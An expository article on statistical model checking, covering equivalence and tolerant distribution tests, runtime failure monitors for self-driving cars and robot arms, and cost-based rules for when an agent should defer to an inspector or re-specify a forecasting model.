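The clearance rule requires an equivalence test. According to *On Optimal Tests for General Interval-Hypotheses* (2014), Westlake introduced the problem of equivalence to applied statistics in 1972, and much of the later discussion concerns medicine. For example, a company might want to show that a new drug has nearly the same effect as an existing one. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a small or careless trial could easily miss one. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) points out that equivalence testing reverses the roles of the two hypotheses.

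For the inspection agent, the hypothesis becomes that the true fault rate is at least 0.02. The agent rejects this hypothesis and clears the group for shipping when z is below −1.645. The test is one-sided because a fault rate lower than predicted does no harm, whereas many equivalence tests have to rule out errors in both directions.

With 100,000 units per group, the two rules agree that A is fit to ship and B is not. With 1,000 units per group, the scores are −2.7 for A and 0.68 for B, so the alarm rule lets the agent ship both groups, but the clearance rule clears only A.

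An agent can apply both rules by computing a 90% confidence interval for each fault rate. The alarm rule raises an alarm if the whole interval is above the limit of 0.02, and the clearance rule clears the group if the whole interval is below it. With 1,000 units, the interval for A runs from 0.003 to 0.013 and the one for B from 0.015 to 0.031. The interval for B includes the limit, so the data don't establish which side of it B's fault rate is on, and the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies.

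This happens often in short records. With 1,000 units, the alarm rule detects the problem in B only about 17% of the time. The clearance rule mistakenly clears B about 1% of the time, and it clears A about 94% of the time. But the clearance rule also often fails to clear a group even when the model is right. If the true rate in B were 0.018, exactly as the model predicts, the rule would clear B only about 9% of the time with 1,000 units. It would take about 13,000 units to clear B half the time and 40,000 to clear it 90% of the time. The rule can't clear any group with fewer than 149 units, because even a record with no faults would be too short to rule out a fault rate of 0.02 at the 5% level.

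Under the alarm rule, the agent no longer gives up a good model once the record is long, but it still relies on an untested model when the record is short. The clearance rule avoids both faults, but it requires a long wait when the model's prediction is close to the limit.

The table shows the expected regret per unit in group B with 1,000 recorded units, assuming the agent inspects any group it doesn't ship. The last column is for an agent that ignores the burden of proof and ships whenever fewer than 20 of the 1,000 units were faulty.

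| True fault rate in B | Alarm rule | Clearance rule | Observed rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 (inspection is better) | 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.018 (shipping is better) | under 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Deciding by the observed rate alone gives the lowest maximum regret in this comparison, which fits Manski and Tetenov's finding about medical trials. An agent that only has to choose between shipping and inspecting, and wants to minimise its maximum regret, has little reason to favour either side. A burden of proof makes sense when one mistake is worse than these figures allow for. An alarm may take up a mentor's time, which favours the alarm rule. A shipped fault may cause harm that nobody included in the losses, which favours the clearance rule.

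Researchers who use structural equation models have the same choice between an alarm rule, which they call the test of close fit, and a clearance rule, which they call the test of not-close fit.

### How close to the limit a test can work

No test can reliably separate a fault rate just below 0.02 from one just above it, so the agent also has to choose the smallest rate above the limit that it can't accept missing. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for rates up to 0.02, and a 95% chance of detecting a given higher rate.

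| Higher fault rate | Regret of shipping, per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 1.00 | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | 0.30 | 25,000 |
| 0.021 | 0.10 | 217,000 |

The number of units needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a regret a tenth as large takes about eighty times as much data. But the errors that take the most data to detect also cause the least regret per unit. An agent that accepts a regret of 0.1 per unit can ignore rates between 0.020 and 0.021.

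*On Optimal Tests for General Interval-Hypotheses* calls a range like this a region of indifference, where the data support neither equivalence nor difference. The paper suggests that in drug development, the decision might then depend on the drug's other properties.

### The cost of tolerance for a whole distribution

The tests so far concern a single fault rate, but an agent might want to know whether its model is approximately right about an entire distribution. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how much data this would take.

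Suppose each observation has *k* possible outcomes. Canonne and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the *k* outcomes. The test must accept the model if the distance is at most ε₀, the tolerance, and reject it if the distance is at least ε₁. Between ε₀ and ε₁, it may do either.

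With k possible outcomes, the required sample is of order √k if the tolerance is zero and of order k/log k if the tolerance is half of ε₁. For a million outcomes, these expressions equal 1,000 and about 72,000. The actual sample sizes also depend on constant factors and on ε₁, but the gap widens as the number of outcomes grows.

The exact test needs so little data because it doesn't require estimating the probability of each outcome. If a model assigns equal probability to 10,000 outcomes, the analyst can count how many pairs of observations match. Any departure from equal probabilities makes matches more common, and a sample of order √k, where k is the number of outcomes, contains enough pairs to reveal a large departure.

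But the number of matches does not measure how far the distribution is from the model. If the probability of one of the 10,000 outcomes rises by five percentage points and the others shrink in proportion, the total variation distance is 0.05 and matches become about 26 times as common. If instead half the outcomes are 50% more likely than under the model and the other half are 50% less likely, the distance is 0.25, yet matches become only 1.25 times as common. A test that allows enough matches to tolerate the first error would therefore miss the second, which is five times as large.

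For intermediate tolerances, Canonne and colleagues give the required sample size, up to a factor of log *k*, as

√k/ε₁² + (k/log k) · max{ε₀/ε₁², (ε₀/ε₁²)²}

The first term is the sample size an exact test needs, and the second is the additional sample needed for tolerance. A small tolerance adds little because the first term still dominates. Earlier tests could tolerate a distance of about ε₁/√k without a larger sample. Canonne and colleagues show that a test can tolerate the smaller of 1/√k and ε₁/k^(1/4). With 10,000 outcomes and ε₁ = 0.2, that raises the distance tolerated without a larger sample from about 0.002 to about 0.01, again ignoring constants.

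The test modifies the usual sum of squared differences between observed counts by dividing each outcome's contribution by a factor estimated from a separate part of the data. This keeps a few large differences from dominating the sum. The analyst doesn't have to know ε₀ to run the test. For a given sample size and ε₁, the test automatically provides nearly the greatest tolerance possible.

The amount of data the test needs also depends on the model, and is largest for models that spread their probability over many outcomes. If a model puts almost all its probability on a few outcomes, the test needs about as much data as it would if only those outcomes were possible. For example, the number of faults in a crate of 250 units has 251 possible values, but the Poisson model with an average of two puts 98.3% of the probability on five or fewer.

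Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the sample an exact test needs while hardly reducing the sample a tolerant test needs. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021) considers an analyst who knows that the true distribution has the same set of probabilities as the model, but possibly attached to different outcomes. With *k* outcomes, an exact test then needs a sample of order log² *k*, which is about 190 for a million outcomes. A tolerant test still needs a sample almost proportional to *k*.

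### Three regimes and the chi-squared test

Particle physicists need tests that tolerate some error. They compare collision results with the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, but they can obtain those predictions only from approximate simulations. A test that ignored the approximations could mistake a flaw in a simulation for new physics. Kania and colleagues study how much error a test can tolerate in such cases before it becomes less able to detect a real discrepancy.

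Their simplest setting has *d* unknown quantities, such as a model's errors in *d* groups of units. The analyst observes each one with independent normal noise of variance 1/*n*. The total error is the sum of the quantities' absolute values, and the test must distinguish a total of at most ε₀ from a total of at least ε₁. The table gives the smallest gap ε₁ − ε₀ at which a test can do this reliably, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for *d* = 10,000 and *n* = 1,000,000.

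| Regime | Tolerance ε₀ | Smallest gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tolerance | Up to √d/√n | d^(3/4)/√n | Gap of 1 for a tolerance up to 0.1 |
| Interpolation | From √d/√n to d/√n | √(d · ε₀/√n) | Gap rises from 1 to 10 |
| Functional estimation | About d/√n | d/√n | Gap of 10 for a tolerance of 10 |

In the free tolerance regime, the permitted errors are too small to distinguish from noise, so the analyst can detect the same discrepancies as with an exact test. In the functional estimation regime, testing is as hard as estimating the total error. Kania and colleagues credit Yuri Ingster with finding the free regime in 2001 and build on Canonne and colleagues' results for the range between the two regimes.

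The interpolation regime arises because noise hides many small errors better than one large one. Suppose the analyst sums the absolute values of the observations. An error of ε in a single quantity raises the expected sum by about ε. The same total error spread thinly over all *d* quantities raises it by only about ε²√n/d, because an error much smaller than the noise barely changes the average absolute value. To detect a thinly spread error of ε₁ without rejecting a concentrated error of ε₀, the analyst needs ε₁²√n/d to be larger than ε₀. Solving for ε₁ gives the gap in the table.

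The sum of absolute values gives nearly the best possible test in all three regimes. The chi-squared test, which adds up squares instead, is just as good when the tolerance is zero, but the tolerance can rise only to about d^(1/4)/√n before the test loses power, compared with √d/√n for the sum of absolute values. In the example, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1.

Two errors of different sizes show why. The first is within a tolerance of 0.1, and the second is fifty times as large.

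| Error | Total | Rise in sum of squares | Rise in sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity off by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| All 10,000 quantities off by 0.0005 | 5.0 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation from noise alone | – | 0.00014 | 0.06 |

Squaring makes the tolerable error look four times as serious as the intolerable one. If the chi-squared threshold is high enough for the tolerable error to pass, the intolerable one will pass too. The sum of absolute values ranks the two errors correctly.

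This does not make the chi-squared test inferior for every purpose. If the analyst defines the total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, testing and estimation are about equally hard and the interpolation regime disappears. Hodges and Lehmann used a weighted version of that distance for their chi-squared test. The choice of distance should therefore reflect how errors cause losses. If each error adds to the loss in proportion to its size, a sum of squares understates the harm from many small errors.

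### Why a single number needs less data

With only one quantity, *d* is 1 and every gap in the table of regimes reduces to about 1/√n. A tolerant test of a single number therefore needs a sample larger by only a constant factor, if the gap the agent wants to detect stays the same. The remaining increase in sample size comes from measuring the error from the limit instead of from the model. In B, the true rate is 0.005 above the model's rate but only 0.003 above the limit. The fit test reaches 50% power at about 2,700 units, and the test against the limit reaches it at about 5,900.

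A decision can depend on a single number even when there are many possible outcomes, because the expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of their probabilities. The agent can estimate the expected loss by averaging the losses in its records, without learning each outcome's probability. Noise in the outcome frequencies partly cancels out in this average, but not in the total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences. With 10,000 equally likely outcomes and 10,000 observations, the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities will be about 0.37, even if the model is exactly right.

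Suppose the clustered fault counts in the crates follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows. If the distribution has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, its total variation distance from the Poisson model is 0.17. That distance is the same whether or not the customer charges 10,000 for a crate with six or more faults, so no fixed tolerance on the distance can give the right answer in both cases.

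The agent can test the share of such crates instead. With an average of two faults per crate, shipping costs 200 plus 10,000 times the share, and inspection costs 500, so the break-even share is 3%. The agent found 25 such crates among 400, or 6.25%. The standard error at a 3% share is 0.85 percentage points, which gives a z-score of 3.8, clear evidence that the share exceeds the break-even value. Without the charge, the agent doesn't need this test.

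For more complicated losses, the agent may not know how its estimate varies from sample to sample. Kania and colleagues describe a cautious test that requires only a bound φ on the estimate's mean squared error. At significance level α, it rejects when the estimate exceeds the limit by more than √(φ/α). With a fault-rate limit of 0.02 and 100,000 units, this test rejects above 0.022, while the z-test rejects above 0.0207. The observed rate of 0.023 in B exceeds both thresholds.

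An agent that tests many groups has to correct for multiple testing. With 1,000 groups, dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.89. The test then needs about 33,000 units instead of 5,900 to detect the problem in B half the time. But if all the groups are within their limits, the probability of any false alarm stays at or below about 5%, however long the records become.

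If the agent repeats the test as new units arrive, it also needs a sequential correction, because each further test at the 5% level raises the overall chance of a false alarm for a group at the limit.

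## Checking single predictions by their effect on the plan

The checks described so far use batches of past records. A self-driving car also needs checks that work while it drives, because a wrong prediction about another vehicle can become dangerous within seconds. The car repeatedly predicts how nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move and plans a path around them. These predictions are often wrong, but many of the errors don't affect the plan. For example, if the car predicts that another vehicle will stay in its lane and it instead turns away from the planned path, the path is still safe, and the plan only has to change if the vehicle turns into the path.

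A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while the system is running. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 proposed monitors that measure an error by its effect on the cost or risk of the plan. Later researchers have found weaknesses in this approach and extended it to other kinds of failure.

### Ranking the observed cost

A planner usually compares possible paths with a cost function, which gives higher values to worse outcomes, such as coming close to another vehicle. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same function to check predictions:

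1. Draw M possible futures for each nearby road user from the prediction model.
2. Calculate the planning cost of each future at each coming time step.
3. When that time step arrives, calculate the cost of the real situation.
4. Raise an alarm if at most n of the M predicted costs are higher than the observed cost.

A vehicle that unexpectedly turns away lowers the cost, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already sampled the futures and calculated their costs.

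Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. The detector has only M samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. A false positive is an alarm without an anomaly. It can occur only if at most n of the samples fall in the top share, which gives the bound

False-positive rate ≤ Σ C(M, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(M − i), summed from i = 0 to n

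where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. A false negative is an anomaly without an alarm. It requires more than n samples in the top share, so its bound is 1 minus the first bound.

With 100 samples, p = 0.05 and n = 1, the detector raises an alarm when the observed cost is at least as high as the second-highest predicted cost. The false-positive bound is 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.037. The false-negative bound is 0.963, which is practically no guarantee. With n = 9, the false-positive bound is 0.972 and the false-negative bound is 0.028. The two bounds always add up to 1, so only one can be informative. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis rather than the detector, which had low rates of both errors in their tests.

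The bounds account only for sampling error in locating the top 5% of predicted costs. They don't show whether a cost in that range is harmful. Even if the prediction model were exactly right, the observed cost would equal or exceed the second-highest of 100 predicted costs, and so raise an alarm, about 2% of the time. With ten road users moving independently, the chance of at least one alarm at a given time step would be about 18%.

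A single alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, just as one crate with six or more faults would be weak evidence against the Poisson model. An alarm is still a reason for the car to react, because its plan was based on a better outcome than the one it now faces.

### Detection scores on driving data

Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, using simulated road users that react to the car. They labelled 2,568 prediction periods by comparing plots of the predicted and true paths, without looking at the planning costs. Only 3.5% contained a harmful prediction error.

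They compared the detector with five others. One raises an alarm when the prediction model gives the observed movement a low likelihood, which makes it the closest to an ordinary fit test. Two are statistical tests for worsening cost that use the same planning costs as the new detector. The fourth calculates the time to a collision if everyone keeps their current speed and heading. The last, based on reachability analysis, checks whether a collision would be possible if other drivers tried to cause one.

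The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of planning cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial cost-deterioration test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform cost-deterioration test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
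| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

All three detectors that use planning costs score above 0.9, far ahead of the likelihood detector. This supports using planning costs more than it supports any particular way of testing them. The error rates are probably too low, because they come from the threshold that worked best for each detector on the same data. Harmful errors are also rare. About 35 out of 1,000 prediction periods would contain one, and the best detector would catch 32 of those while raising 81 false alarms.

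Farid and colleagues also set the detector's threshold from the bounds alone, with p = 0.05. The version designed to keep false positives below 5% had a false-positive rate of 3.4% but missed 28.8% of the harmful errors. The version designed to miss at most 5% of them missed 13.9%. They explain that the person labelling the data often counted less extreme costs as harmful too. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35% of predicted costs, so the conventional 5% was a poor tolerance for this task.

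The spread of the predictions also matters. In the examples of missed errors, the model's predictions were wrong and so spread out that even a dangerous outcome didn't rank high enough to be flagged. In the examples of false alarms, other vehicles were very close and the predictions were so narrow that a small deviation counted as extreme.

A second test used logs of human driving from nuPlan and another collection, nuScenes. None of the drives involved a collision. The likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the cases, compared with 8.8% for reachability and 5.4% or 6.4% for the new detector, depending on its setting. In one case that the new detector flagged and reachability missed, a pedestrian at a crosswalk moved quickly towards the car after the model had predicted they would stand still. The drivers' own cost functions were unknown, so Farid and colleagues used a substitute based on distance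 and time to collision.

### Hazards that the car does not perceive

The detector calculates the observed cost from what the car perceives, so another vehicle that the sensors miss adds nothing to it. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) addresses such failures by comparing the plan's risk in the perceived scene with its risk in plausible alternative scenes.

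Their monitor relies on another program to identify faults in perception, for example when the radar reports an obstacle that the camera doesn't. It then generates alternative scenes, such as one with an obstacle where the radar located it. It predicts how the original scene and the alternatives will develop, and calculates the cost of the planned path in each.

Let A be the cost in a future drawn from the perceived scene and B the cost in a future drawn from the plausible scenes. The relative scenario risk is

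R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where θ is a cost that A stays at or below with probability p. If the car has overlooked a vehicle far from its route, B is similar to A and the risk is low. If the overlooked vehicle is about to cross its path, B is likely to exceed θ.

The monitor can't calculate R directly, because A and B depend on each other in an unknown way and it can only sample them separately. But it can calculate a lower bound. Let v be the probability that B is at most θ. The probability that both costs are at most θ can't be greater than p or v, so

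R ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p

The monitor raises an alarm when this bound, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds a chosen limit, which was 0.9 in the experiments. Without the allowance, p = 0.95 and v = 0.05 give a bound of 0.947, which raises an alarm. With the same p and v = 0.5, the bound is only 0.47, so a failure that gives the plan an even chance of exceeding θ raises no alarm. The limit applies to a probability and doesn't depend on how much harm would follow, though Antonante and colleagues suggest using several limits for different levels of danger.

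They tested the monitor in the nuPlan simulator on 100 hand-designed scenarios. In these, the car overlooked an obstacle, detected one that didn't exist, measured one wrongly, misread a traffic light or misjudged its own position. A collision occurred in 24 scenarios. The best version of the monitor raised an alarm in 22 of these and in five of the other 76.

The table compares it with a monitor based on collision probability and one based on reachability. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a collision, recall is the share of collisions that a monitor caught, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

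| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 4.7 s |
| Collision probability | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 4.3 s |
| Reachability | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 7.1 s |

All three monitors caught nearly all the collisions, so the difference in F1 comes from false alarms. Relative scenario risk responds only to the danger that an error adds, while the other two monitors apply a fixed limit to the danger in the whole scene. If a vehicle cuts in and the car perceives it correctly, those two may still flag an unrelated error, such as a wrong speed for a distant cyclist, as the cause of the danger.

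However, Antonante and colleagues made the task easier than it would be on the road. They created the plausible scenes by adding small random errors to the simulator's true scene, for example 0.2 metres in position. In a real car, the monitor would have to construct these scenes from faulty sensor data. The score of 0.86 also comes from the best of three settings tried on the same scenarios, and the other two scored 0.70 and 0.79.

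The statistical guarantee does not apply to the best setting either, so only experiments support that setting. It used p = 0.99 and 1,000 samples, for which the allowance for sampling error is 0.039. The formula adds this allowance to p, so it requires a cost that at least 102.9% of the samples don't exceed, which is impossible. By the same formula, a useful guarantee at p = 0.99 would require about 15,000 samples.

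### Regret in hindsight

In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) ran the planning-cost detector on 96 simulated driving scenes, and it flagged every one. The prediction model had learned from recorded traffic, but the simulated drivers behaved differently. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the predicted costs were so far off that the observed cost always seemed abnormal. An agent that deferred after each of these alarms would be no better off than one that used an omnibus test with plenty of data.

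One proposed method measures regret after the drive. For each decision, it replaces the predicted movements of other road users with their real movements. It then finds the action the planner should have chosen and compares its reward with that of the action the planner took. This comparison doesn't use predicted rewards, so a poor prediction model can't distort it in the same way.

Differences in reward are hard to compare between scenes. In one scene, the car expected a stopped truck to move off, so it changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic. The regret was 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, giving exponentially more probability to actions with higher rewards. On this scale, the regret is 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

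The scenes with the largest prediction errors overlapped by only 35% with the scenes with the highest regret. One scene had a large error because the model kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but this did not affect the car's plan.

The high-regret scenes were also useful for training. Retraining part of the prediction model on 20 of them reduced collision cost in high-regret test scenes by 65%. Retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it by 33%, and using all 76 available scenes reduced it by 89%. But there were only three high-regret test scenes, so these percentages are very uncertain.

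Nakamura and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real wheeled robot moving near a pedestrian. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction brought the robot too close to the person, 0.053 when a wrong prediction made no difference, and 0.078 when the prediction was right. These figures come from only a few staged encounters.

Regret in hindsight differs from the regret used in the inspection example, which compares expected losses. If the inspection agent ships a unit from group A that turns out to be faulty, the regret in hindsight is 98, the difference between a loss of 100 and an inspection cost of 2. It averages about 0.78 per unit across group A, even though shipping those units is the right decision. A high value in a single case may therefore reflect bad luck. The method also requires data on what happened next, so it can select scenes for study or retraining but can't warn the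 car in time.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

A car can drive safely and still fail to do what its user wants. It may skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or take a route it doesn't have enough fuel to finish. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor that checks for these failures as well as collisions.

Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. At each step it checks whether the car would be safe and could still complete its mission within the remaining fuel budget. If not, it rejects the command and the car falls back to slowing down and following its lane.

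Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator. They introduced faulty commands and ran each method 108 times with the same faults and traffic conditions.

| Monitor | Success rate | Fault detection rate | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Driving safety, with prediction | 0.48 | 0.00 | 2.8 |
| Driving safety, by collision avoidance (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 49.6 |
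| Driving safety, with a backup controller (Simplex) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, with prediction | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The three monitors that checked only driving safety had no information about the mission, so they could not have detected these faults. The monitor that checked mission rules in the current state is a more informative comparison. It detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate was no higher than without a monitor because, as Tsai and Hariri explain, it often intervened when the mission was already in trouble.

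Their own monitor also worked poorly when it predicted only one step ahead, with a success rate of 0.52 and about 17 fallbacks per run. Predicting four steps ahead raised the success rate to 0.72 and reduced fallbacks to about five per run. Predicting further ahead made little difference.

In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. This part of the test was probably small, since the average success rates and fallback counts are all multiples of one sixth.

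The monitor had triggered the fallback in all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, but in 24 of them the car still had a driving-safety failure. Better detection alone would not have prevented these failures, because the fallback of slowing down and staying in lane was not enough to recover.

### From detection to useful intervention

Other recent studies have tried to predict failures earlier or more accurately. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, built a collision predictor for Baidu's Apollo driving software and tested it in the CARLA simulator. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous moments than other monitors did, with a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. EvoEye also searches for situations in which the predictor makes mistakes and retrains it on them. This can reveal mistakes before they happen in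 a real car, but only in situations that the simulator can reproduce.

The novelty of an input is a poor proxy for danger to the plan. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the novelty of camera images barely predicted planning errors. A simple monitor that used the car's motion, planned path and driving command did better than one that used the planner's internal representation. The driving command alone predicted disagreements over heading with an AUROC of 0.795. These disagreements are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score fairly well just by recognising turns.

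*ReAP* (2026) monitors robot arms by combining a detector of visible failures with a predictor that takes the planned action into account. In two simulated examples, one where a mug tilted and one where a gripper drifted off course, the predictor raised an alarm before the detector did. In a third, the gripper rotated too far and only the predictor raised an alarm. The study also includes stacking plates, picking up cubes and folding cloth on real robots. The individual runs illustrate how the two parts can complement each other, but they can't establish how often the predictor is right.

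A correct warning doesn't help if the car doesn't act on it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes two simulated encounters in which the car failed to do so. In one, a safety monitor requested braking for animals crossing the road, but the car kept its original plan because that plan had a higher score. It braked later and still collided. In the other, a monitor of the planner's uncertainty had to give a warning in three consecutive updates before the car would respond. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

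Acting on alarms can also do more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation with robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the robot's state at regular intervals and restarted it from the same point many times with different responses, to compare what happened with and without an intervention.

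In one set of 66 failed attempts, 14 would have had a reasonable chance of success if the robot had continued from some saved point. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it pauses, withdraws its arm and tries again. In the other 32 attempts, neither response had a reasonable chance of working from any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have prevented the failure.

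A robot can also respond to an alarm by stopping and starting again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how rare false alarms must be for this to do more good than harm. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. In their main test of one model, 13.7% of attempts failed, each after 220 steps. A monitor that counted the steps since the arm last made progress caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping then saved an average of 87 steps, worth about 0.09, while each unnecessary reset cost about 1.24, including the repeated attempt. The monitor would therefore reduce the total cost only if it interrupted fewer than 1.01% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but it interrupted 7.25% of them.

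In the two main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. No real monitor in those tests was clearly better than never intervening, whether the robot reset or used the scripted recovery. Yet standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. With weaker robot controllers, which failed more often, one type of monitor did reduce losses in three of six evaluations.

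These results depend on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so missing one only wasted time. If a missed failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. The study also did not include a monitor that calculates how a prediction error affects the cost of the plan, so it does not show whether the planning-cost detector would have done better.

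## Deciding when an alarm should lead to deference

The agent should hand over the decision when it expects deferring to prevent more loss than it causes. An alarm alone doesn't show this, because an intervention can cause more loss than it prevents even when the alarm is correct, as often happened in the experiments with robot arms.

### When deferring pays

Sending a unit for inspection is deference on a small scale, since an inspector then decides whether the unit is fit to ship. Suppose the fault rate in group B is either 0.018, as the model estimates, or 0.023, and let q be the probability that the agent gives to the higher rate. Shipping a unit costs 1.80 on average at the lower rate and 2.30 at the higher one, so its expected cost is

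1.80 · (1 − q) + 2.30 · q = 1.80 + 0.50q

Inspection costs 2, so it is worthwhile when q is above 0.4. The agent should therefore inspect B at q = 0.45, even though its model is more likely to be right than wrong.

This assumes that the inspector catches every fault. If the inspector catches only a share s, the missed faults still cost 100 each. Inspection saves 100 × s × the fault rate, so it is worthwhile only when the expected cost of shipping is above 2/s.

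| Share of faults caught | Break-even rate | Inspection pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0200 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.0211 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.0222 | 0.84 |
| 85% | 0.0235 | never |

If the inspector misses more than about 13% of faults, the agent should ship B even when it is certain that the rate is 0.023. The alarm would be correct, but the inspector would catch too few faults to justify the cost.

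An alarm should affect this decision only by changing q. With 1,000 records from B, the test against the limit of 0.02 raises an alarm about 17% of the time if the true rate is 0.023 and 1.6% of the time if it is 0.018. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about ten. This raises a q of 0.2 to about 0.72, so the agent should inspect, but it raises a q of 0.05 to only about 0.35, so the agent should keep shipping.

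Inspection can also be worthwhile without an alarm. The test raises an alarm only if there are at least 28 faults among 1,000 units. Suppose q was 0.3 and the agent finds 23 faults. That count is 1.9 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so q rises to 0.45, which is enough to justify inspection. An agent that can list the plausible rates and give them sensible probabilities should base its decision on the count itself, rather than just whether it triggered an alarm.

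The agent could also consult a mentor about the whole group. Suppose the decision covers 10,000 units and the mentor can establish the true rate for a fee of 600. When q is below 0.4, the agent would ship without advice. The advice would save 0.30 per unit if the rate were 0.023, so the expected saving is 3,000q. When q is above 0.4, the agent would inspect without advice. The advice would save 0.20 per unit if the rate were 0.018, so the expected saving is 2,000(1 − q).

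The saving exceeds the fee when q is between 0.2 and 0.7. After the alarm, q was 0.72, so the agent should inspect B without consulting anyone. Advice is most valuable when the agent is least sure what to do, and strong evidence of an error can make advice unnecessary if the agent knows the remedy.

### Forecasting models that are actionably wrong

Companies face the same problem when they maintain forecasting models. They can update a model's parameters routinely, but looking for a new form, such as one with a trend or a seasonal pattern, takes more work. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, proposes changing the form when

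q · K · c_B > c_R

Here q is the probability that the current model is actionably wrong, K is the number of future periods affected, c_B is the loss per period that the replacement would avoid, and c_R is the cost of the change, including staff time and disruption from unstable forecasts. The same rule applies to consulting the mentor when q is below 0.4, with K = 10,000 units, c_B = 0.30 and c_R = 600.

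A model is actionably wrong if replacing it would reduce losses enough to justify the replacement. Katz points out that a model can be almost certainly false and still be adequate for the decision. It can also perform well on average and be actionably wrong in the periods that matter most. With 100,000 records from group A, the agent could be nearly certain that the rate is 0.008 rather than 0.005. The probability that its model is wrong would then be close to 1, but the probability that the model is actionably wrong would be close to 0, because shipping is the right choice at both rates.

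If the true model is on a fixed list, the probability that the current model is wrong sets an upper limit on q. The company can use this limit as a quick first screen. If the rule would not justify a change even at the limit, the company can keep its current model. Otherwise, it still has to estimate how much a change would save. The screen does not work if the true model may not be on the list.

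Katz tested several policies on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, with 36 successive forecasts for each series and up to 12 model forms to choose from. He divided each forecast error by the series' typical change over a year. In the main test, which used forecasts three months ahead, never changing the form raised the average error by only 0.87% compared with searching for the best form every month. Searching every four months was as accurate as searching every month and took 28% of the computing time. Policies of changing the form at the slightest sign of a problem did worse, by up to 3.4%.

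Katz also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5%. Every fixed schedule from two to twelve months was equivalent to monthly searching, although several differences were statistically significant. Because the schedules performed so similarly, an alarm could improve on them only slightly.

One alarm was a tracking signal, a method from the 1960s that divides a running average of the signed errors by a running average of their absolute values. A ratio near 1 or −1 means that the errors are consistently in the same direction. The policy of searching when this alarm went off made about nine searches per series and was more accurate at most forecast lengths than a schedule with five searches. It had no detectable advantage at any length over a schedule with nine, so the signal mostly made the policy search more often, which a fixed schedule can also do. Katz explains that the ratio starts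 at 1 or −1 after every reset, so three errors in the same direction are enough to cause another search.

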